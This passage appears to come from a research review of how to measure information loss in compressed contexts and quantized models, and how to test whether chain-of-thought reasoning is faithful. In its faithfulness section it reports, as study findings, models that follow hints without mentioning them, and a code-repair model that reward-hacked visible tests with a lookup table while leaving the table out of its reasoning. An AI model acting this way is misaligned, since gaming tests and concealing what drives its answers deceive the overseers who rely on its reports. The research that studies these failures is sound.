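A check that doesn't use the model's output did better than JS. Lei and Liu gave the question and the deleted sentence to a reranker, a small model trained to judge whether a text is relevant to a query. It picked the supporting sentence in 75.7% of the pairs with unchanged answers. SELD was 7.0 points better overall, but for the smallest model the difference was too small to be reliable. Someone running a compressor knows what it removed, so they could get much of the benefit by checking whether the deleted text is relevant to the question.

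SELD's signal is spread over tokens that the model would almost never output. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, SELD passed 73.2% of the time with only the 10 most likely tokens, 78.6% with 100, 81.0% with 1,000 and 82.3% with all tokens. Without the 1,000 most likely tokens, it still passed 82.4% of the time. This weakens the case for storing only a short list of likely tokens. An experimenter who can read the model's hidden states can instead measure the angle between the final hidden states, from which the model computes its logits. This measure passed 82.5% of the time.

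SELD was less reliable when the model still answered correctly given an unanswerable MuSiQue context. Each unanswerable context was compared with an equally long one that kept all the supporting paragraphs. SELD scored the unanswerable context higher 67.2% of the time and JS did so 58.1% of the time, but with only 141 different questions, the difference could be due to chance. For the smallest model, SELD scored the unanswerable context higher exactly 50% of the time.

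### When compression also loses the answer

The ranking reverses when the task is to detect answers lost through compression. Lei and Liu tested this with several compressors on questions from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. They counted an answer as lost if its F1 score fell from at least 50 out of 100 to zero. For two models, the table compares AUROC on this detection task with the pass rate on sentence deletions that left the answer unchanged.

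| Check | Silent loss, pass rate (%) | Lost answer, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answers agree | 50.0 | 96.7–97.8 |
| Drop in the original answer's log-probability | 53.9 | 81.4–83.9 |
| JS | 70.3 | 81.2–83.2 |
| SELD | 82.7 | 71.8–78.6 |

Both results for answer agreement follow largely from the definitions. A silent loss leaves the answer unchanged, so answer agreement can't detect it, whereas an answer whose F1 has dropped from 50 to zero must have changed. The other scores fall between these extremes according to how much weight they give the top answer. If the model switches from "Lyon" to "Milan" and its other preferences stay the same, JS changes a lot, while SELD may barely change because these are only two tokens among tens of thousands.

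The two kinds of check work better together. Lei and Liu converted SELD and answer agreement to percentile ranks and averaged them. They then tested how well the average detected either a changed answer or the deletion of a supporting sentence that left the answer unchanged. The average had an AUROC 2.8 points higher than SELD alone and 16.2 points higher than answer agreement alone.

Neither SELD nor JS worked well for ranking ordinary compressor outputs by how much evidence they kept. These outputs also differ in length and in what else they omit. When Lei and Liu compared LLMLingua-2 outputs of similar length that had left the answer unchanged, both scores were close to chance, with no measurable difference between them. SELD did better than JS where Provence had clearly kept or clearly lost the evidence, with an AUROC of 62% to 94% in six groups, compared with 55% to 73% for JS. But a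 larger model that judged whether the passages were sufficient did better than SELD in eight of 23 comparisons and worse in four, with no clear difference in the rest. SEL-Pairs shows that lost evidence can be detected under controlled conditions, but a threshold that works across questions and compressors would be much harder to find.

The questions were all in English, most required combining several facts, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The labels mark sentences that support an answer but may not be strictly necessary for it. In a test by Jain and Vedam, for example, removing two supporting passages together did far more damage than removing either one alone.

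SELD's results also concern shortened text, not latent context. Lei and Liu tried to include two KV-cache compression methods, but for most models they tried, the software didn't reproduce the ordinary outputs closely enough even with compression turned off. The formula doesn't rule out comparing p_E with p_Z, but such a test would also need a mismatched control.

### Overflow in soft tokens

Research on soft tokens has mostly looked for losses that make the answer wrong. *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues, 2026) defines "token overflow" as the point at which compressed vectors no longer contain enough information to answer a question. In the experiments, a case counts as overflow if the model answers correctly with the text but incorrectly with the vectors. This excludes silent loss, because the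 answer has to go from right to wrong.

They tested the single-vector compressor xRAG on questions the model had answered correctly with the full text, then trained classifiers to predict overflow from different kinds of information. The table shows the classifiers' AUROC.

| Information given to the classifier | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, predictability and redundancy of the text | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.541 |
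| Statistics of the compressed vector | 0.568 | 0.529 | 0.533 |
| The model's attention to the vector | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.623 |
| Vectors for the passage | 0.687 | 0.662 | 0.653 |
| Vectors for the passage and the question | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

The statistics measure, for example, whether a vector's values are concentrated in a few dimensions. They distinguished xRAG vectors from ordinary tokens almost perfectly but hardly predicted overflow. This makes sense because whether a vector holds enough information depends on the question. Adding the question to the passage vectors raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07.

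The classifiers in the last row use only vectors available before the model starts processing its input. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states instead had almost the same results, from 0.713 to 0.733. Belikova and colleagues conclude that compression itself determines the loss. But some wrong answers may occur because the model misreads its input, and a classifier might predict those errors from the vectors too.

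Part of the improvement from adding the question may also be unrelated to the passage. A model that can answer a question from memory will usually be right even with a useless vector, so a classifier could do fairly well by learning which questions are easy. A classifier that receives only the question would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

This approach adds an early warning, so a system could run the classifier first and supply the original text whenever it predicts overflow. SELD needs no training, but it requires running the model on both the original and the compressed context. Unless the system has already processed the original, this loses much of the computation that compression saves. The classifiers avoid the extra computation but need labelled examples of failures. At an AUROC of 0.72, they would also rank a random failure below a random success 28%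 of the time.

In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025), Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues asked a model using xRAG to reconstruct passages that had each been compressed into one vector. For passages from outside xRAG's training data, the reconstructions contained only 28% of the original entities, such as names of people and places. On TriviaQA, the model scored 77.3% with the full text and 69.1% with xRAG, but it also scored 59.0% with no text. On HotpotQA, it scored 66.4% with the full text, 29.7% with xRAG and 27.6% with no text, so the vector added only 2.1 points.

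Better compressors can have the same problem on particular datasets. *AdaMem* (Sakhno, Davydenko and colleagues, 2026) gives more soft tokens to passages that seem more relevant. With 25 retrieved passages, it scored 84.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.4% for the full text and 71.9% for no context. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 29.2%, which is 88% of the full-text score of 33.1% but slightly below the no-context score of 29.4%. The comparison is rough because AdaMem also trains the model that reads the soft tokens, but on average the compressed passages appear to have given no benefit on BioASQ. In the same experiments, the vectors from xRAG, which was built for single documents, produced lower scores than no context on all six datasets.

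A compressor can also replace evidence with what it learned in training. In *When Less is More*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed texts with altered facts, such as a statement that Einstein was born in France, and then asked about those facts. They varied the size of the compressor and kept the model that read the vectors the same. At a compression ratio of 4 to 1, answers matched the altered text 84% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter compressor, but only 74% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger compressor still scored higher on reconstruction (0.97 versus 0.94 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences). Guo and colleagues could detect the substitution only because they had changed the facts.

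## Does a small divergence mean that the model still reasons as before?

A small enough KL divergence does guarantee that the model's leading answer stays the same. Suppose that under the original distribution p, the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by a margin m. Mirzanejad proves that the same answer also leads under q if

KL(p ‖ q) < m²/2.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far probabilities can move for a given KL:

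Σ |p(*a*) − q(*a*)| ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q)).

For another answer to catch up with the leading one, the probability that the leading answer loses and the probability that the other gains must add up to at least m. The sum on the left includes both changes, so the right side must also be at least m. This requires KL to be at least m²/2, so no other answer can catch up if KL is below that value.

In the factory example, the model gives Lyon a probability of 0.80 and Milan 0.15 when shown the text, so m is 0.65 and the limit is about 0.211 nats. The latent context is 0.092 nats from the text, so Lyon must still lead. The no-evidence condition is 0.535 nats away, and Milan leads in that condition. The limit is slightly lower than necessary, because Milan can't tie with Lyon until KL reaches 0.244 nats. If the top two answers had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the limit would be only 0.00125 nats. Since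 m can't exceed 1, the guarantee never applies once KL reaches 0.5 nats.

Mirzanejad tested the guarantee by restricting one attention head to four earlier tokens. The guarantee applied in 152 of 180 cases across three models, and the top token changed in only four of the other 28. Replacing a whole document with vectors will usually change the distribution more than restricting one head, so the guarantee would probably apply less often.

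It also covers only one question at a time. An average KL below the limit doesn't protect any particular answer. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves a version for averages that uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For any threshold h,

share of top tokens that change ≤ share of positions with a margin below h + 2 × average total variation / h.

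If the average total variation is 0.02 and 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2, at most 30% of the top tokens can change. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, however, the share that changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation, which would be about 2% here.

For longer answers, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, can change. The limit is √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for the whole answer. At 2 nats, the limit reaches 1 and no longer restricts the change. *VeriCache* reports a rate of 0.023 nats per token, which adds up to 2 nats after about 87 tokens.

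An unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the evidence survived, which is why Lei and Liu designed SELD.

### Merging hidden states in a frozen model

*SemanticFold* (Liu and Huang, 2026) tests whether a compressed model that stays close to the original on one measure also does so on others. The first few layers of a frozen model process a text normally, then the method merges selected pairs of neighboring hidden states and passes the shorter sequence to the remaining layers. At a compression ratio of 1.7, 170 states become 100. A small trained module takes a weighted average of each pair and adds a learned adjustment, which it also applies to the unmerged states.

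They measured four things:

- Text prediction: how probable the model finds a fixed continuation of a passage
- Distance from the original: KL from the original model's distribution to the compressed model's, at the answer position
- Readability: whether a simple probe can recover the correct answer from the final hidden state
- Accuracy: whether the correct label scores highest among the possible labels

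With Qwen3-1.7B at a ratio of 1.7, accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.8). But the compressed model predicted text better than the original, with an average loss 0.135 nats per token lower. In control runs, applying the learned adjustment without merging anything lowered the loss by 0.221 nats, while averaging the pairs without any trained module raised it by 0.101, so the improvement came from the adjustment. Much of the gain is probably because the module was trained on Wikipedia text and the test passages also came from Wikipedia.

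This is a good reason not to judge compression by text prediction, but it isn't evidence against judging it by divergence. A model that predicts a text better than the original model does must have a different distribution, so its KL from the original model can be large.

The probe results suggest that some of the errors came from misreading rather than lost information. The probe recovered the correct answer on 22 of the 50 questions that the original model answered correctly and the compressed model didn't. Some of those 22 may have been lucky guesses.

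Liu and Huang studied divergence directly using 450 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The model had to answer each question with a single token, without writing out any reasoning.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Mean KL | Median KL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 34.4 |
| Adjustment without merging | 0.097 | 0.062 | 34.9 |
| Merging, with the end of the prompt protected | 0.527 | 0.497 | 31.3 |
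| Merging, with all unmerged states copied exactly | 1.281 | 1.160 | 28.9 |
| Full method | 1.404 | 1.238 | 29.8 |

Protecting the end of the prompt means leaving up to 16 of its last states unmerged. Compared with the full method, this cut the mean KL from 1.404 to 0.527 nats, but accuracy rose by only 1.56 points, with a 95% interval from −3.11 to 6.22. The interval contains zero, so the experiment doesn't show that protection improved accuracy. As Liu and Huang point out, it doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same either. The full method had lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, so a complete recovery is also within the interval. A large drop in KL therefore isn't proof that accuracy has recovered, but the results don't show that the two are unrelated, since accuracy mostly falls as KL rises across the table.

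The 1.56-point increase comes from a net gain of seven correct answers. Protection corrected 64 answers and made 57 others wrong, so 27% of the questions changed between right and wrong. The KL-margin guarantee could have ruled out few of these changes, because at the median KL of 0.497 nats it requires a margin of about 0.997.

The mean and median don't show whether KL fell on the questions that protection corrected. It would help to compare KL across the corrected, newly wrong and unchanged answers, and to calculate the divergence over the answer labels alone, since the published KL covers the whole vocabulary while accuracy depends only on the labels. For example, if merging makes the model more likely to begin with "The" instead of a label, KL rises even if the ranking of the labels is the same. Protecting the end of the prompt, where the cue to answer appears, may have mainly fixed problems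 like this.

The results were different for a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Protection corrected 31 answers and made 37 wrong, while the full method raised accuracy from 22.4% to 26.7%. The model answered so few questions correctly to begin with that it may have been guessing on many of them.

### Changes that accuracy conceals in quantized models

Research on quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, better supports using divergence. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, which they called "flips". On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, KL divergence and the share of flips had a rank correlation of 0.981.

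Flips from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct can nearly cancel out because models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for incorrect ones. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones, some of them to correct answers. In principle, much larger changes can leave accuracy the same. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove that two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly may share only 20 correct answers.

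Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, extended such comparisons to 120 combinations of model, test and precision. Two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B had similar MMLU accuracy (32.2% and 32.1%) and similar rates of flipped answers (2.48% and 2.94%), but their total variation from the original was 0.055 and 0.221. Teuken-7B was a more extreme case. On a test of physical common sense, its accuracy fell by 0.2 points and 4.84% of its answers flipped, but its total variation was 0.560.

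The flips and the total variation aren't directly comparable, because Qamar and colleagues scored answers by the probability of each complete option but measured total variation at the first token after the prompt. A large total variation may mean that the model would begin its response differently, even if it still prefers the same option. They also describe divergence as a measure of fidelity to the original model, not of correctness. In their experiments, two small models answered "true" to every question in a yes/no reading test, at every level of precision. A quantized version that matched one of these models perfectly would also answer "true" every time.

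KL values from different experiments are also hard to compare. When Felicio compared versions of the same model on the same text, the version with the higher KL had fewer changed top tokens in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. On mathematics, for example, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the KL, so the same average KL corresponds to fewer changed top tokens than on ordinary prose.

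Very small divergences also need careful arithmetic. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, understated the mean KL of two nearly lossless 8-bit models by 19.0% and 4.4%. It also gave negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of their tokens, although KL cannot be negative.

### Better and worse changes

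Even an accurate divergence doesn't show whether the changed answers got better or worse. Nikolić and colleagues separate the number of changes from their direction. If V answers change between right and wrong, and a share f of those become right, then on a test with N questions

new score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N.

Comparing the protected version of SemanticFold with the full method gives a V of 121 and an f of 0.529, which produce the 1.56-point gain.

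Across 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, KL had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the average benchmark score. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, with KL of at most 0.064 nats, the correlation was zero. But in those 17, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The same pattern appeared less clearly in a second model.

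Some of this is expected, because versions with nearly equal scores are hard to rank by any measure, and 17 is a small sample. A test on individual programming problems partly avoids this difficulty. Nikolić and colleagues took problems that only one of two quantized versions had solved, and picked the version with the lower KL on that problem. This identified the successful version only 42.3% to 49.4% of the time, depending on the pair, which is no better than chance. They suggest the reason is that many different programs can solve the same problem, so a program can differ from the original model's wording and still be correct.

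Felicio gives an even clearer example by comparing two methods of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. On grade-school mathematics problems, both pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B diverged from the original by about 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. Felicio measured the divergences with teacher forcing, so they don't capture how an early error affects the rest of a solution that the model writes itself.

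To show that compression preserved reasoning accuracy, researchers therefore have to measure accuracy, and they should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. If the limit is two points, the whole confidence interval for the change must lie above −2. This can take many questions. With 450 questions, Liu and Huang's interval extended about 4.7 points on either side. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 1.5 points on either side would take roughly 4,350 questions.

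Two models can also have the same answer distribution on a question but reach it differently. On the problem about 17 boxes of 6 with 4 broken items, one model might multiply and subtract, while another might have memorized "98" from a similar problem in its training data. Both could give "98" a probability of 0.99. Changing the number of boxes would help tell them apart, because the model that had only memorized the answer would probably still output "98".

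## Can the same test show whether an answer depends on written reasoning?

A model's own chain of thought can take the place of the document in these tests. Unlike latent reasoning, it is text that an experimenter can read and edit. The experimenter compares the model's answers with and without the reasoning, just as they compare p_E with p_0 to test a passage. But unlike a document from an outside source, the reasoning is written by the model after it reads the question, and the model still has access to the question when it answers. The question can therefore affect the answer through the reasoning or directly.

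Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6 and adds that a professor guessed 96. The model writes a calculation that never mentions the professor, then answers "96". A reader would blame an arithmetic error, although the real cause was the guess. Jia and colleagues describe such cases in terms of two paths. In faithful reasoning, information flows from the prompt (P) to the chain of thought (C) and from there to the answer (A). A shortcut runs from P straight to A. They set three requirements for faithful reasoning:

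- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading C, is low.
- Completeness: the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has the reasoning, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Written reasoning can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. A calculation that ends in "so the answer is 102" is sufficient, even if the model would have answered "102" without it. Reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete, as when a model narrows five options down to two in writing and then, without explaining the choice, picks the one the professor guessed.

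### Blocking one of the paths

An experimenter can stop the answer tokens from attending to some of the earlier tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Jia and colleagues use this to obtain three distributions:

| The answer can draw on | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Prompt and reasoning | p(A \| P, C) |
| Reasoning only | p(A \| C) |
| Prompt only | p(A \| P) |

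They then calculate two divergences:

KL-DE = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

KL-DE measures the direct effect of the prompt and should be low if the reasoning is complete. KL-Nec, which should be high if the reasoning is necessary, is the same comparison as KL(p_E ‖ p_0), with the reasoning as the evidence. KL-DE is a new kind of comparison because it keeps the evidence and removes the question.

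The mask for KL-Nec removes the reasoning completely, since the prompt comes first and its hidden states contain nothing from later text. The mask for KL-DE can leave information from the prompt behind, because the model computed the hidden states of the reasoning tokens while it was reading the prompt. The state at a full stop, for example, could carry the professor's guess even if no word mentions it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the same mask in *CASE* to make models answer from their reasoning, and they acknowledge that it doesn't remove this information. A KL-DE of zero therefore doesn't prove that the written words were enough. To test that, an experimenter would have to run the model again on the reasoning text alone. Wang and colleagues found that masking the question gave better accuracy than deleting it, which would make sense if the hidden states hold more than the words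 do.

Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to each token. If L_A is the loss on the answer (minus the log of its probability) and e_t is the input vector for token t, the sensitivity is the length of the gradient:

g_t = ‖∂L_A / ∂e_t‖

Two ratios then show where the sensitivity lies:

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over P) / (sum of g_t over P, C and A)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over C) / (sum of g_t over P, C and A)

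If the sums for the prompt, reasoning and answer are 2, 6 and 2, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. These scores don't use a mask, so the prompt's share still includes its effect through the hidden states of the reasoning, which avoids the leak in KL-DE. But gradients describe only very small changes to a token, and a long chain of thought may get a high Grad-Nec simply because it has many tokens to sum.

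To test whether the written reasoning is sufficient, Jia and colleagues give it to a separate reference model and measure that model's uncertainty about the answer. Using the original model would be circular, because it might predict the answer from its own vague reasoning better than an outside reader could.

### A ranking that came out backwards

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four frontier models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The entropy measure and both gradient measures did. KL-Nec also differed significantly between the models, but it rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B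 as more faithful.

Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec has some bias but don't identify its source. The choice of questions may partly explain it. Every question included a hint strong enough to change the answer, and the hint stayed in the prompt when the mask blocked the reasoning. If a model writes "the hint suggests B, so I'll choose B", it will probably still choose B from the hint alone. KL-Nec is then small, even though the written reasoning accurately described how the model chose its answer.

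The success of the other measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time. The significance tests show that the models differ on each measure, but not that faithfulness causes the difference. The two gradient measures are shares of the same total, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### When the model is nearly certain

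KL-DE has a separate problem with models that are nearly certain of their answers, like the code-repair model that Jia and colleagues trained. In an invented example with two possible answers, blocking the prompt always divides the odds of the model's answer by 1,000:

| Odds with the prompt | Odds with the prompt blocked | KL-DE (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 3.89 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
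| 100,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 0.01 |

The prompt shifts the logits by the same amount in every row, but KL-DE is almost 400 times as high in the first row as in the last. If blocking the prompt instead made the most certain model equally certain of the other answer, KL-DE would rise from 0.01 to 11.5 nats. For a nearly certain model, KL-DE is therefore close to zero when the answer stays the same and very large when it changes. JS would limit the large values, but it would still be close to zero when the answer stays the same.

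The gradient ratios largely avoid this problem. With two possible answers, let p be the probability of the model's answer and z its lead in logits. The gradient for each token is

∂L_A / ∂e_t = −(1 − p) ∂z / ∂e_t.

The factor 1 − p shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but it is the same for every token, so it cancels out in the ratios. On the code-repair model, Grad-DE varied much more smoothly with certainty than KL-DE, and Jia and colleagues used the gradient measures as their main measures.

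They still recommend KL when nobody outside a company can access a model's weights. The experimenter can give the closed model's prompt, reasoning and answer to an open reference model and calculate KL from the reference model's probabilities. Using a reference model is riskier for measuring necessity than completeness, because if it can solve the problem by itself, KL-Nec will be small however much the closed model relied on its reasoning.

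### Closing the shortcut during training

Jia and colleagues also tried to weaken the shortcut during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to a problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They tested four methods. All leave the responses and scores alone and change only how the model learns from them:

- Update mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while the update is calculated.
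- Gradient mask keeps normal attention but stops the learning signal from passing through those connections.
- CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient gave the highest accuracy when the guess was wrong. Jia and colleagues then changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how far the answer distribution moved. After ordinary training, changing the prompt moved it farther.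 With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the reasoning moved it about as far as changing the prompt, or farther.

In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to repair code and rewarded for passing visible tests. Under every training method, it learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning, and the gradient mask didn't help. With the other three methods, it appeared far more often, so someone reading the reasoning could see how the model cheated. A 12-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

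The third experiment used ordinary mathematics problems, with no hints in training. Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training with CoT Gradient on 1,000 test problems with wrong hints added. The two models followed the hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, about 90% of its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly, while this share fell during ordinary training. The two models were equally accurate without hints. The two masks required too much compute to test on this 7-billion-parameter model.

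### Corrupting one step at a time

Another approach is to measure how much one wrong step reduces the model's lead for the correct answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduce an error such as "15 × 2 = 32", cut off all the later steps and read the logits for the answer. They calculate

LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

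NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. It is 0 if the error has no effect, 100 if it reduces the lead to zero, and negative if the lead grows. Ye and colleagues include S, the average spread of the model's logits on intact reasoning, to make models comparable. But each model has a single S, so it cancels out in the second formula, and the comparison between models depends entirely on dividing by the original lead. If the odds fall by a factor of 1,000, NLDD is 300 for a model that started at 10 to 1, and 60 for one that started at 100,000 to 1. Less certain models therefore still get higher scores for the same shift, though the distortion is much smaller than with KL.

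Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. The table shows the results for PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | PrOntoQA accuracy (%) | PrOntoQA NLDD | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 20.6 | 100 | 96.7 |
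| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100 | 84.3 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | −52.5 | 100 | 61.5 |

NLDD distinguishes the three models on the logic puzzles, but accuracy doesn't. Gemma's lead for the correct answer grew by about half when its reasoning was corrupted. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's answer was already determined and that the written steps interfered with it. The corrupted reasoning was also cut short, which could explain the increase too. Cutting the reasoning at the same point without adding an error would separate the two effects.

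On the third task, closing nested brackets, Gemma got every answer wrong. But a probe predicted the nesting depth from its hidden states with 82% accuracy, so the model seems to have tracked the depth without using it in its answers.

The "decay" in the title refers to the position of the error. Ye and colleagues report that errors matter most about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and much less after that, and they suggest pruning the remaining steps. But the peak varied by model and task. It came as early as step 5 of 8 for one model on GSM8K, and at the last of 16 steps for two of the three models on the logic puzzles, which left no later steps to prune. Ye and colleagues also point out that a low score can mean the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer.

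### Do these tests measure only consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model could compute its answer one way and produce its explanation another way, and the two could still always agree.

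They also ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, and found that the results conflicted. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% on tests where the answer should change and 100% on tests where it should stay the same, because the edits hardly affected its answers.

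Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIFT* that if one model uses its reasoning and another doesn't, but both respond identically to every intervention, no detector that sees only the responses can tell them apart. This is true almost by definition. It matters most when edits have no effect, because an edit that changes the answer shows that the text had some influence. They also found, across 14,996 pieces of reasoning, that random seeds caused over 80% of the instability in detectors' verdicts, so a single run is a poor basis for calling an explanation unfaithful.

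The best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is to make a narrower claim. Once a model has written its reasoning, the text is an input to the answer, so editing the text directly tests whether the answer depends on it. Such dependence doesn't show that the text describes how the model solved the problem. For example, a model might guess "98", write a calculation to match, and then copy "98" from the last line. The answer would depend on the text, even though the model made up the calculation after guessing the number.

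Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, accept the objection and edit the model's weights instead. They train the model to be less likely to produce one of its reasoning steps, then ask the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the knowledge in that step. To check for general damage, they asked 20 other questions from the same dataset, and about 95% or more of the answers stayed the same.

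The researchers compared unlearning with adding a mistake to the written reasoning, using four models and four datasets. Unlearning changed the answer to a larger share of questions in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and the added mistake changed 16.2%. A model can ignore a mistake in its context if it still knows the correct fact.

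Unlearning measures something different from a divergence test. Tutek and colleagues used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning, so it didn't need the text in any of them. The method can show that a written fact matches knowledge the model uses, but not that the model uses the text it wrote. It also can't prove that reasoning is unfaithful, because a model may have several ways to reach the same answer and unlearning may remove only one.

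### Steps that are used but replaceable

The same problem affects edits to the text. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 102. 102 − 4 = 98. Check: 98 + 4 = 102." If an experimenter changes the first result to 112 and leaves the rest unchanged, the model will probably still answer "98", because it can get the number from the second step or the check. The first step may have contributed to the original answer even though the model can produce that answer without it.

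Such redundancy seems to be common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from the reasoning of four models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and had a judge produce an answer from what was left. At every level of difficulty, more than 90% of the steps made no difference. This shows that the judge could do without any one of those steps, but it is weaker evidence of what the original model used.

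The result also depends on what replaces the reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, using a score that rises toward 1 as answers depend more on the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the score was 0.042, because the model could usually answer from the question alone. When they replaced it with an argument for a different answer, the score was 0.962, because the model usually followed that argument. KL-Nec resembles the test with dots, so it would miss the dependence shown by the second test.

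Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, compare three ways of testing a step. On GSM8K, they measured the average drop in the log-probability of the original answer for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only for accuracy:

| Change to the reasoning | Average drop (nats) |
|---|---|
| Replace the step with an irrelevant fact, keep later steps | 0.43 |
| Replace the step, let the model rewrite later steps | 0.58 |
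| Remove the step and everything after it | 3.47 |

Replacing an early step has little effect on the answer if the last step still contains the calculation that produces it. The last method avoids this problem, but it counts the effect of all later steps as part of each step's effect.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to detect steps that are useful but replaceable. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes. In the box problem, altering the check might lower the probability of "98" by only 0.01 when the earlier steps are correct. When the earlier steps are wrong, the probability might be 0.04 with an altered check and 0.60 with a correct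 one. The score is then (0.01 + 0.56) / 2, or 0.285, whereas the first test alone would suggest that the check did nothing.

Many steps score close to zero even on this measure. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps was removed. The score may still miss steps that matter for reasons other than their numbers, such as steps that choose a method.

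The score does seem to reflect something inside the model. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones, then added the difference to steps that contained an error the model had ignored. At the most effective layer, this made a 7-billion-parameter model switch from a right to a wrong answer in 55.0% of cases, apparently because it had started to use the faulty step. Adding a random vector did so in 4.0% of cases.

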